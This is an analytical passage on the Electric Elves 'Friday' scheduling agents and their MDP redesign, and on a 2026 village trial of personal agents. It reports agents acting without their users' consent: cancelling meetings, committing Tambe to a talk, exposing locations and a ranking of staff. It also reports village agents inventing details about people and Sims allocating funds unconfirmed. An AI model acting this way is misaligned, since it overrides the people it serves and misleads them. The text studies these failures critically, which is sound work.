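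These guarantees apply only within the MDP. If Friday's location data showed a user in the corridor when he was in his office, his office rule would not apply. The MDP also didn't model what other people's Fridays might do. A user's lunchtime ban stopped his own Friday from moving a meeting to noon, but a colleague's Friday could still do so.

For bans, though, the guarantee doesn't depend on most of the designers' estimates, because the algorithm needs only a list of the states an action could lead to, not their probabilities. If the designers put a Palm user's chance of replying in the next minute at 2 per cent and the real figure was 10 per cent, Friday might choose a poor time to act, but it would still obey every ban. The guarantee fails only if the model rules out something that can happen, or if Friday misjudges which state it is in.

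### An experiment with ten constraints

Scerri and colleagues measured how much users' constraints narrowed Friday's choices. They pooled the constraints from all the Elves' users, which yielded ten distinct ones, then added these to the delay MDP one at a time, in five different orders, and counted the policies that remained.

| | No constraints | All ten constraints |
|---|---|---|
| States Friday could enter | 2,760 | 1,580 |
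| Average number of actions available in each state | 3.289 | 2.476 |

The constraints removed 1,180 states, or 43 per cent. Scerri and colleagues also report a 50 per cent reduction in the "size" of the strategy space, but they measured this on a logarithmic scale. A policy picks one action in every state. A rough calculation from the averages in the table shows that the number of possible policies has about 1,400 digits without constraints and about 600 with them. The constraints therefore removed nearly all the possible policies, but still left far too many for anyone to choose among by hand.

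They also saved computing time. Applying them took some extra work, but value iteration then had fewer options to consider, and the total time to produce a policy fell by 28 per cent. The researchers repeated the test on three artificially enlarged versions of the MDP, in which Friday made decisions more often. In the largest, with 4,400 states, the time fell by 53 per cent.

No real agent had all ten constraints, because no single user was able or willing to supply that many. Scerri and colleagues take this as evidence that the MDP was still necessary, since nobody would write enough rules to determine everything their agent did. With fewer constraints, the savings for an actual user would probably have been smaller. The experiment didn't test whether constraints prevented mistakes or made people happier with their agents.

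### Why add rules to an agent that already weighs costs?

By the MDP's calculation, a constraint can never improve the result, because it only removes options. A constraint helps only if the model is wrong about the user, or if the user wants a guarantee that a calculation of averages can't provide.

Both were plausible in the Elves' office. A user who knew that he always answered at his desk could correct the designers' general estimate with one rule. A ban also gives certainty, whereas a large penalty only makes an action less likely. If the penalty for moving a meeting into lunchtime were 5 and the expected harm from the alternatives were 8, Friday would move the meeting unless the user had banned such moves.

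A ban therefore also overrides the interests of everyone else in the meeting. The reward counts the time that colleagues spend waiting, but Friday considers rewards only after applying the constraints. It could leave eight people sitting in a meeting room because the most sensible delay would cut into one person's lunch. The researchers had redesigned Friday largely because the old version did not take the team into account, and a user's constraints could bring that problem back.

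A broad ban on acting alone could bring back the earliest fault, in which Friday asked a question and waited indefinitely for an answer. The office rule would be much safer because it would apply only at meeting time, when the user was near his workstation. It would have changed nothing in the earlier worked example, where Friday would already have given a user at his desk about 19 minutes to reply.

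Users had to word their rules carefully. Taken literally, a ban on every action except "ask" would also ban waiting for the answer, so Friday would have to keep asking for as long as the rule applied. A ban on meetings at exactly 12 p.m. would still allow one at 12:05. Users could cover the whole lunch hour with comparisons such as "greater than", which the tool accepted.

He also had to foresee what might go wrong and describe it using features that the MDP recorded. For example, Tambe might have wanted to forbid Friday from cancelling meetings with his division director. But the features that Scerri and colleagues list for the delay MDP don't include who else is attending, so he might have had to forbid all cancellations or write a rule for each meeting with the director.

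Almost two decades later, in *Let's Keep It Safe*, Mandel, Best and colleagues (2019) still found very little research on how people specify such constraints. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh move some of the work of specifying constraints from the user to the agent. When their agent can't find a plan whose side effects it knows to be safe, it asks the user about particular side effects, aiming to ask about as few as possible before it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. The user has to answer more questions but no longer has to think of every danger in advance.

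## Did the redesign stop the mistakes?

Scerri and colleagues, who built the Elves, report that the agents never repeated any of the four serious errors after the MDP replaced C4.5. They treat this as the clearest sign that the new approach worked. The agents still made occasional mistakes, but these usually meant asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary, a minor problem compared with a cancelled research meeting.

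The design itself explains part of this record. Friday was barred from rescheduling a meeting a fourth time, so it could not delay another one almost 50 times, and the reward made it unlikely to cancel the group's research meeting. Daily use really tested the redesign only on the other two errors, the cancelled meeting with the director and the unwanted talk.

### Who would have noticed an error?

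The evidence that those errors didn't happen again is the testimony of people who both built and used the system. USC Viterbi said Tambe and his research group used themselves as "guinea pigs". No outsider checked the agents' decisions, and the researchers published no log of errors. They kept other records, including auction logs and a count of the actions Friday took for each meeting, so they probably had some of the data for an error log.

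The missing log matters less for serious errors, because people would notice them without it. If an agent cancels a weekly research meeting, about ten people find out within the hour. The researchers had also been frank about the failures of their first version, which is some reassurance that they would have reported serious failures of the second. But that reassurance is limited, because the early failures helped to justify the new design and later ones would have counted against it.

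Small errors are harder to assess. Suppose Friday delays a meeting by 15 minutes and its user walks in five minutes after the original start. His colleagues might find the delay considerate or annoying, but nobody would report it as a catastrophe. To know whether it was the best choice, someone would have to quantify the annoyance and work out what would have happened without the delay. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't easily determine whether the agents' decisions were optimal, because users' feedback was subjective. They claim only that the decisions were reasonable, which users could judge.

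### When did the new version take over?

The claim is stronger the longer the new version ran without a serious error. The researchers don't say when they made the switch, but their papers narrow down the date.

Scerri and colleagues were still testing C4.5 in March 2000. Pynadath and colleagues were still using it after the agents had run continuously for a few weeks, and they listed the wrong cancellations as a problem for future work. If those weeks began on 1 June, the official start of continuous operation, C4.5 was still in use in the second half of June.

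The researchers chose an MDP for closing auctions because the one for meetings had already worked well. They report the time at which the auction MDP closed bidding for the research meeting of 20 July 2000. If it did so live, the meeting MDP must have been running by early or mid-July.

That suggests the switch came in late June or the first half of July, but this is an inference. The researchers compared closing times using log files, and if they ran the auction MDP on those logs afterwards, the switch could have come later. It could also have come earlier, because Scerri and colleagues say that several people began using the agents daily only after the MDP had replaced C4.5, and they date the heavy use from June. This is hard to reconcile with Pynadath and colleagues' account of about ten people using C4.5 agents for weeks, unless those weeks came before 1 June or the researchers regarded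 them as a trial.

A rough calculation, which the researchers did not make, shows how much the date of the switch matters. It assumes that all four errors happened between 1 June and the switch, and that serious errors occur independently at a steady rate.

| Assumed date of the switch | Old version in use | New version in use until 31 December | Errors expected at the old rate | Chance of seeing none |
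|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | 6 weeks | 24 weeks | About 15 | Less than one in a million |
| 31 October | 22 weeks | 9 weeks | 1.6 | 20% |

The evidence fits a switch in mid-July much better than one at the end of October. If the switch came in mid-July, the clean record is very unlikely to be due to luck, although luck would be a good explanation if the switch came at the end of October.

Even 24 weeks without a serious error wouldn't show that such errors had become very rare. At the 95 per cent confidence level, that record is compatible with an average of one every eight weeks. The claim presumably also covers the time the system ran after December, but it had fewer users then, so there were fewer chances for errors.

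### What else changed?

The researchers never ran the two versions side by side, and other things changed besides the agents' reasoning. The researchers occasionally stopped the system to fix bugs. Some users forbade their agents to act alone in certain situations, which could have prevented errors whatever method the agent used. As people got to know the agents, some began arriving early so that Friday wouldn't delay their meetings. And because the group dropped C4.5 after a bad run, some improvement was likely even if the replacement had been no better.

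These explanations probably account for only part of the improvement. The redesign removed specific faults, such as a five-minute limit that applied regardless of where the user was. Better user habits wouldn't have stopped Friday from acting on a bad rule after five minutes without a reply.

The researchers could have tested this more directly with old logs, as they did for the auctions, by running the old decision trees on situations the new MDP-based agents had faced and counting how often the trees would have cancelled a meeting when those agents had asked the user or waited. This would have separated the effect of the new reasoning from the other changes, though it wouldn't have shown how users would have reacted.

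### How many meetings did the agents handle?

The two main accounts disagree about how much work the agents did.

| | Chalupsky and colleagues | Scerri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings monitored | 1,128 | Nearly 700 |
| Meetings rescheduled or delayed | 285 (25%) | About 50% for most users |
| Share of those changes made by agents alone | 230 (81%) | Usually 50% or more |

One possible reason is that Chalupsky and colleagues counted over a longer period. Scerri and colleagues' figure covers June to December 2000, or about 100 meetings a month. At that rate the agents would have reached 1,128 meetings in about May 2001. But Chalupsky and colleagues give no end date for their count, and their graph of the agents' messages covers the same seven months. A longer period should also contain more changed meetings, yet Chalupsky and colleagues' 285 is fewer than 350, half of Scerri and colleagues'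 700.

That last comparison isn't decisive. The definitions differ, since Scerri and colleagues include regular meetings that people cancelled, for example when they were travelling. Also, a figure that held for most users may not hold for all the meetings combined.

The two articles may also count meetings differently. If three people with Fridays attend a meeting, it could count as one meeting or as three. An average of 1.6 Fridays per meeting would turn 700 into about 1,128. That average is plausible in an office where many meetings had two people, some of whom had no agent. But neither article mentions such a difference, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

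On either count, the agents often acted alone. If the 230 changes fell within the seven months, they averaged about one a day. Scerri and colleagues also mention many thousands of decisions about autonomy, which must include far more than one decision per meeting. They may be counting each time Friday looked up its next action.

These figures count what the agents did without separating good delays from needless ones, and they may include some weeks under C4.5. The 55 changes people made by hand could be corrections of an agent's decisions or cases in which the user acted first. Some users had fewer than 20 meetings over the seven months and others had more than 250, so the clean record comes largely from a few busy people.

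Chalupsky and colleagues add that members of the group now sent each other few emails about running late and spent less time waiting in meeting rooms. They give no measurements from before or after, but the group could hardly have missed the change in emails.

### What happened in the auctions?

The records for choosing presenters are more detailed. The table is adapted from Chalupsky and colleagues, with the year added. The first value in each winning bid is capability and the second is willingness.

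| Research meeting in 2000 | Bids | Winner | Winning bid | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | 7 | Scerri | (1,1) | Human |
| 20 July | 9 | Scerri | (1,1) | Agent |
| 27 July | 7 | Kulkarni | (0,1) | Agent |
| 3 August | 8 | Nair | (1,1) | Agent |
| 31 August | 4 | Tambe | (1,1) | Agent |
| 19 September | 6 | A visitor | None | Human |
| 31 October | 7 | Tambe | (1,1) | Agent |
| 21 November | 7 | Nair | (1,1) | Agent |

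The agents therefore settled six of the eight auctions. Scerri and colleagues leave out the 21 November auction, so they list seven, of which the agents settled five. They also give 3 August twice, where Chalupsky and colleagues give 3 August and 31 August, and they put all seven auctions in 2001.

The year is certainly a mistake, because elsewhere in the same article Scerri and colleagues date three of these auctions, with the same numbers of bids, to 2000. The repeated 3 August looks like a slip for 31 August, since the winner and the number of bids match. They don't explain why one auction is missing, but their article draws on earlier conference papers, so they may have reused a table from before 21 November.

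The group meant to hold an auction every week, but it canceled several of the summer's meetings because of conference travel and holidays. In the auction for 31 August, the agent chose a presenter after only four of the nine users had bid.

Shriniwas Kulkarni won the auction for 27 July even though his bid described him as willing but not capable. Scerri and colleagues take this as a sign of flexibility, since the group got a presenter even without an ideal bid. Their reading has some support, because the auction MDP closed this auction later than the ones before and after it and so seems to have waited longer for a better bid. But the capability value came from the matchmaker's descriptions of what people could do. Either those descriptions were wrong about Kulkarni, or the agent assigned the talk to someone who wasn't suited to it. The researchers don't say how the talk went.

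The table also can't show whether Friday ever again volunteered someone against his will. If an agent wrongly bid that its user was willing, the bid would appear as (1,1), just like a correct one. Nothing suggests that Tambe objected to either of the talks he won here, but the only evidence that the error never recurred is again the researchers' statement.

### Did Friday follow the best strategies?

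Scerri and colleagues also compared Friday's behaviour with their equations in six situations. For each one, they put their estimates of reply times, the harm from waiting and decision quality into the equations, then looked at what the MDP did. In their notation, e means giving the user control, D means delaying the meeting and A means letting the agent decide.

| Meeting and user's location | A | e | eA | eDA | The MDP's strategy |
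|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, user active: in his office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDeDA |
| Small, user active: away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDeA |
| Small, user active: at the meeting place | 14.8 | −200,000 | 39.2 | 39.1 | eA |
| Large, user passive: in his office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDeA |
| Large, user passive: away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDeA |
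| Large, user passive: at the meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 | eA |

For a small meeting with the user in his office, acting at once is worth 14.8, asking and then acting is worth 41.9, and asking and waiting indefinitely is worth −277. The size of the very large negative numbers in the same column means little, because the penalty for waiting grows exponentially.

If we ignore the opening delays, the MDP chose a strategy with the highest value in every row. Scerri and colleagues mention a slight discrepancy in the first row, but their printed values don't show one. In the fifth row, asking and acting at once had the same value.

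Ignoring the opening delays is a large omission, though, because in four of the six situations the MDP's plan began by moving everybody's meeting twice. The table has no value for a strategy with two opening delays, so it can't show whether the time gained by delaying was worth the disruption.

Judged by these values, choosing the right moment to take control back from the user mattered far more than being able to delay the meeting. In the first row, asking the user and taking the decision back at the best moment adds about 27 units to the value of acting at once. Adding a delay raises the value by only another 0.15 in that row and lowers it in the other five. Yet Scerri and colleagues emphasise the delays when they explain why Friday no longer makes errors like the cancelled research meeting.

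The same researchers supplied the estimates for the equations and designed the MDP, so the match between the two shows only that they built what they meant to build. If they misjudged how much colleagues mind waiting, both calculations could be wrong and still agree.

There is less evidence from real meetings. Scerri and colleagues plotted how many actions Friday took for each meeting, not counting "wait". The number varied and was sometimes several, so Friday did use different and fairly long strategies in practice. The plot doesn't show whether those strategies were right for the meetings.

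In the researchers' test on randomly generated situations, the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70 per cent of cases. This test is even weaker evidence about the Elves' mistakes, because it involved no real decisions. The old five-minute time-out also transferred control twice, first to the user and then back to the agent. The 70 per cent figure therefore supports taking control back at a well-chosen time, but it doesn't show how often an agent would need anything more elaborate than the old strategy with better timing.

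### Would different weights have changed Friday's behaviour?

The designers had chosen the weights in Friday's reward themselves, and a small misjudgement might have produced very different behaviour. To check this, Scerri and colleagues varied one weight at a time and computed a new policy for each value. They then counted the states, out of 2,800, in which Friday would ask, delay, announce that its user was coming, or announce that he wasn't.

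As the penalty for rescheduling rose, Friday delayed meetings in fewer states and announced its user's absence in more. It asked in more states at first and then in fewer. Scerri and colleagues say nobody had reported this pattern before.

An invented example shows how it can arise. Suppose the user has an even chance of being late. If he is late and the meeting hasn't moved, his colleagues lose 4 units. Delaying the meeting prevents that loss but does *c* units of harm. Asking the user does 0.5 units of harm and always gets a correct answer at once.

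- Delaying without asking costs *c*.
- Leaving the meeting alone costs 2 on average.
- Asking costs 0.5 + 0.5*c*, because Friday then delays only if the user really will be late.

Friday should delay the meeting without asking if *c* is below 1, and leave it alone if *c* is above 3. A delay does so little harm in the first case, and so much in the second, that Friday can choose confidently without knowing the user's plans. Between those values, the right choice depends on the plans, so Friday should interrupt the user to ask.

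When the researchers varied the weight on colleagues' waiting time, Friday also asked the most questions at intermediate weights, but for a somewhat different reason. At low weights, waiting did little harm and neither did Friday's mistakes, so it acted without asking. It also acted without asking at high weights, even though its decisions were poor, because waiting for a user who might not answer was too risky. It became more willing to delay a meeting for a third time as well, which it normally avoided.

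Varying the value of a meeting without the user had larger and less regular effects. This value affects both how much Friday gains from announcing that its user will attend and how good Friday's own decisions are likely to be.

Small changes to any of the three weights made little difference around the settings the group used, so the agents' good behaviour didn't depend on the designers having guessed each number exactly. Scerri and colleagues warn that policies in other settings could be much more sensitive, since all three tests included ranges in which a small change had a large effect.

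The researchers also varied the average reply time and the penalty for interrupting the user. Friday asked more often when the penalty was low or a quick reply was likely. If the penalty was low enough, it sometimes asked even when it expected a long wait. As replies became slower, the number of questions stayed fairly level and then dropped quite suddenly. This happened because the gap in quality between the user's decision and Friday's often fell within a narrow range, so the expected loss from waiting began to exceed the gap in many states at about the same point. An estimate of someone's reply time therefore needs to be fairly accurate only near the drop.

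These tests all count states rather than meetings. A state that Friday entered every day counts the same as one it never entered, so a small change in the total could still affect many real meetings. Two policies could also have Friday ask in the same number of states, but in different ones. The researchers changed only one weight at a time, so they didn't test the effect of several being slightly wrong together. And if a weight was badly wrong to begin with, finding that small changes to it made little difference would mean only that a small correction wouldn't have helped.

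## What problems did the redesign leave?

Well-chosen weights could reduce only the harms that Friday's reward function counted, such as rescheduling, waiting and interruptions. The function had no term for how much an agent revealed about its user, or for what people did to stop their agents from acting. By 2002 the researchers had noticed both problems and described them as a tradeoff for spending less time on coordination.

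### A web page that showed where people were

Each Friday agent continually posted its user's location on a web page. Members of the group often checked the page instead of going to look for someone, and the researchers counted this among the system's benefits. But users felt they had less privacy, because their agents were always monitoring them and colleagues could see where they were.

The redesign relied heavily on the same location data. Friday used a user's location to estimate how soon the user would reply and how likely he was to arrive on time. A user who left his GPS receiver at home would have kept his location private, but Friday would then have had to guess whether he was driving or at his desk, and would have timed its questions worse.

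But better timing didn't require the web page. In the airport example that USC Viterbi reported, Tambe's agent needed his GPS position to work out that he would be late, but his colleagues only had to know when to expect him. The group could have taken the page down and kept the new reasoning, although people would have had to look for each other again. Friday would still have tracked everyone, and colleagues would still have learned from each delay that somebody was not where he should be.

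The tool for setting rules in advance restricted only the actions in Friday's model. Posting a location was not one of them, so a user could not write a rule to keep a doctor's appointment off the page.

The group also included students and senior researchers. A page that helps colleagues find each other can also show a supervisor how long a student spends at her desk, even if no one intends that use.

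The researchers also raised a concern about the security of users' credit card numbers in lunch orders, but they do not report any theft. Unlike the concern about the location page, this one had little to do with teamwork, and ordinary security measures could have dealt with most of it.

### Arriving early to satisfy the agent

Some users preferred to reach meetings a minute or two early, in case their agents decided that they were late and delayed the meeting. Friday's reward did not count this extra time, because it penalized waiting only when a user arrived after the scheduled start. If eight people each arrive two minutes early, they spend 16 minutes in total, about as much as seven people would lose waiting for an eighth who was two and a quarter minutes late.

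These users had reason to worry about some meetings. In the policy for a 3:00 meeting described earlier, Friday didn't delay anything until 3:05, so a user could be one minute late without triggering a delay. But for some other meetings, the MDP began with two delays before it asked the user anything. The policy was a table of about 2,800 states, so users couldn't easily tell which kind of meeting they were about to attend, and it was simpler to arrive early than to learn what the agent would do.

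The researchers report that most users nevertheless felt comfortable with their agents and often used them. They attribute this to the absence of catastrophically bad decisions, which must refer to the period after the MDP took over. People can trust an agent's decisions and still dislike being watched by it, so the report doesn't establish how users felt about the location page.

### A ranking of employees

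In the 2008 retrospective, members of the project still called the deployment successful, but they listed privacy and social norms, along with adjustable autonomy, as research issues they had not anticipated. The short list of drawbacks from 2002 had become one of the project's main lessons.

*Incident 44* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, reports a problem that was not among the drawbacks listed in 2002. According to its full description, the agents violated the office's privacy and social norms by publishing users' locations and "revealing an employee value hierarchy used to deconflict meetings".

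The description leaves out how the ranking got out and who saw it. The same sentence also mentions the location page, which the researchers had set up on purpose. The cause matters for preventing a repeat, because better security might have stopped an accidental leak, whereas the location page was working as designed.

The retrospective is the only report attached to the entry, so the database adds no independent evidence. Some of its classifications are also doubtful:

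- The AI Incident Database gives the incident date as 1 July 2008, although another field on the same page correctly gives June 2000. Anyone sorting incidents by the main date would place the Elves eight years too late.
- It rates the agents' autonomy as "medium", which means that a person oversees the action resulting from the system's decision. For meetings, "high" would be closer, since the agents made most of the changes by themselves.
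- It lists psychological harm but also calls the case a near miss. By the entry's own account, the locations and the ranking did become known, so the label makes sense only if it refers to some worse harm that might have followed.

The entry's summary doesn't mention the wrongly cancelled meetings, the meeting that moved almost 50 times or the talk that Tambe didn't want to give. Someone who knew the Elves only from the database would think of them as a privacy case.

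An office assistant program needs to rate people so that it can decide, without asking, which of two clashing meetings is more important. A human secretary makes the same judgement when she moves a student's appointment to make room for the director, but she doesn't write down a number that the student might later see.

The redesign still needed such numbers. The old decision trees had used people's seniority, and the new reward included a value for each user's presence. Without this information, an agent would make worse decisions for the team.

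Even if the numbers had been kept secret, colleagues could have inferred something about them from the agents' behaviour. Suppose a student's meetings gave way to a colleague's in all five of their clashes. Random choices would produce that result only about 3 per cent of the time, so the student could reasonably conclude that the system ranked her lower. She might be wrong about the reason, since her meetings may have been easier to move, but she could still feel insulted.

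### The Travel Elves at DARPA

The users at ISI had built the agents themselves or worked beside people who had. DARPA, which had funded the project, liked the results enough to ask for its own version. The office system needed detailed information about its users' calendars. DARPA eventually received the Travel Elves, agents that monitored trips instead and probably needed to know much less about users' daily activities.

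*Beyond the elves* (Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues, 2008) reports that the deployment at DARPA "did not go exactly as planned". It presents the deployment as a source of lessons and of new research into making agents more intelligent. Of the article's six authors, only Knoblock had also co-written the 2002 *AI Magazine* description of the Elves.

The trouble at DARPA is a reason not to assume that success among the builders would carry over to other workplaces, but it is much weaker evidence about the redesign described here. A program that monitors flights mainly has to get the facts right and tell the right people. It seldom has to decide how long colleagues should wait for one person's answer, so the Travel Elves' success or failure would show little about whether the reasoning about meetings was sound.

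### One decision at a time

The researchers acknowledged in 2002 that Friday's new model treated each decision in isolation and left out whether people could undo it.

An agent that ignored the others could ask needless questions. Suppose two people are missing from the same meeting, and there is a 60 per cent chance that the first one's answer will delay the meeting long enough for both. If both Fridays ask at once, they interrupt two people, but if the second waits for the first person's answer, they interrupt an average of 1.4. The researchers also considered the opposite case, in which one agent is about to take a decision back from its user but it is known that another agent will keep waiting. The first might as well wait too, because acting early may not save the team any time.

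To reason in this way, a Friday would have to track the other agents' situations as well as its own. Each Friday has about 2,800 states per meeting, so two Fridays have up to 7.8 million combinations. Many would be impossible because both agents would be describing the same meeting, but the researchers still expected such interactions to make the reasoning substantially more complex.

Friday could also misjudge how soon a busy user would reply. Suppose a user at his workstation deals with questions one at a time and needs five minutes on average for each. The chance that he answers a question within five minutes is 63 per cent if it is first in the queue, but only 8 per cent if it is third. Within 19 minutes, roughly how long Friday should wait in the earlier example, the chances are 98 and 73 per cent. Friday would still use the higher figures for the third question, so it would ask too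 often and wait for answers that were unlikely to arrive in time.

This probably did little harm at ISI. The busiest users had somewhat more than 250 meetings in seven months, fewer than two per working day, so Friday would rarely have had several urgent questions about meetings at once. The problem would be much worse for a person with a dozen agents working on different tasks.

Leaving out reversible decisions may have been a bigger problem. In the earlier example of a user with a Palm, whose decision was worth 9 more than Friday's, acting at once gave 0.80 and the best of the five plans gave 1.94. Suppose Friday acted at once but let the user reverse its decision within 20 minutes, and a reversal did 2 units of harm. The user has a 28 per cent chance of replying in time, and each such reply would gain 9 − 2, or 7. This would raise the expected value from 0.80 to about 2.8 without keeping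 anybody waiting.

In this example, acting first is still the best plan as long as reversing the action does less than about 5 units of harm. It would therefore suit a small delay or a provisional announcement, but it would suit a cancellation only if the user replied before the others made new plans.

The researchers suggested two further extensions. An agent might take advice from its user without handing over the whole decision, for example by asking only whether he was already on his way. It might also use temporary measures besides changing the team's arrangements. Both could have reduced how often Friday had to choose between interrupting someone and deciding alone.

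Some follow-up work addressed the problem of asking too many questions. In *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004) described a system in which a few people supervised many uncrewed aircraft. It kept the Elves' planned sequences for handing over control, but also represented each coordination task separately so that the software could judge which tasks would benefit from human input. A mobile agent, a program that moves between members of the group, then took the decision to a person or made it alone.

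This design should help when there are far more decisions than people to make them. Giving each decision to one mobile agent might also stop several agents from working on the same question independently, though Scerri, Sycara and Tambe presented only initial results. The main parts of the design don't deal with undoing decisions. Moving from an office to a fleet of aircraft avoided most of the privacy problem without solving it, because an aircraft has no personal privacy to lose when others know its location.

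The retrospective of 2008 also outlined continued research on some of the concerns that the Elves had raised.

### A village with 239 agents

In June 2026, a much larger group tried living with personal agents at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long gathering in Northern California. Edge City, which organises temporary villages, and the Cosmos Institute, which supports people building AI, offered an agent to every participant who stayed more than a day. The agents could read the village calendar, sign their users up for events and negotiate introductions with each other. The organisers' own account, the Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, reports 239 agents and 4,866 messages from participants, about 20 per agent.

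As at ISI, the people were much slower than the software. When two agents agreed on an introduction, their negotiation typically took 4.9 seconds, but it typically took 20 hours from finding a match for both people to accept it. At ISI, when Friday asked users whether they wanted to give a talk, they took two days on average to decide. But an unanswered introduction did not leave a room full of people waiting, so there was less reason for the village's agents to go ahead without an answer.

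The agents found 9,688 possible connections and showed people 572 of them, and 147 of those led to a conversation. About twenty residents wrote policies for how their agents should negotiate, although the organisers had not suggested it. The Elves' users had also wanted to set rules in advance, and in both groups the people who wrote rules knew a lot about software. Other users might be less willing or able to write them.

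The village had its own problems with personal information. One early tester's agent included invented details in a summary of the tester, who could not tell where they had come from. Other agents attributed ideas to people who had never had them. Friday had also wrongly concluded that its user, Tambe, would be willing to give a talk, but it had over-generalised from a few real examples.

In the second week, the organisers encouraged residents to ask their usual chatbots for a written account of the information those chatbots had about them. Residents could remove anything they didn't want to share before giving the account to their village agents. This let them choose whether to share each piece of information, which a continually updated location page does not allow.

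Agents that each served their own user also caused trouble for the group. In the village, they used up a shared supply of credits for running the language models. The Cosmos Institute suggests they may also have overloaded people's attention, but the evidence for this is less clear. Ivan Vendrov, who kept notes on the opening week, heard from four or five people who wanted to meet him after a single talk, which could easily happen at a crowded event without any agents.

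The closest parallel to Tambe's unwanted talk came when residents let AI personas called Sims help distribute a community fund. The residents gave their Sims values and a speaking style, and each Sim estimated how much good different amounts of money would do for each proposal. A program combined the estimates and allocated $10,000 in ten rounds. The residents did not confirm the final allocation before the system recorded it.

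The Sims' owners had at least chosen to create a representative and told it what they valued, whereas Tambe's agent had acted without his answer. One owner said a Sim "did vote pretty much how I would have", and another liked her Sim but corrected one of its votes. Residents created 82 Sims, so these two comments give little idea of how often the others voted as their owners would have wanted.
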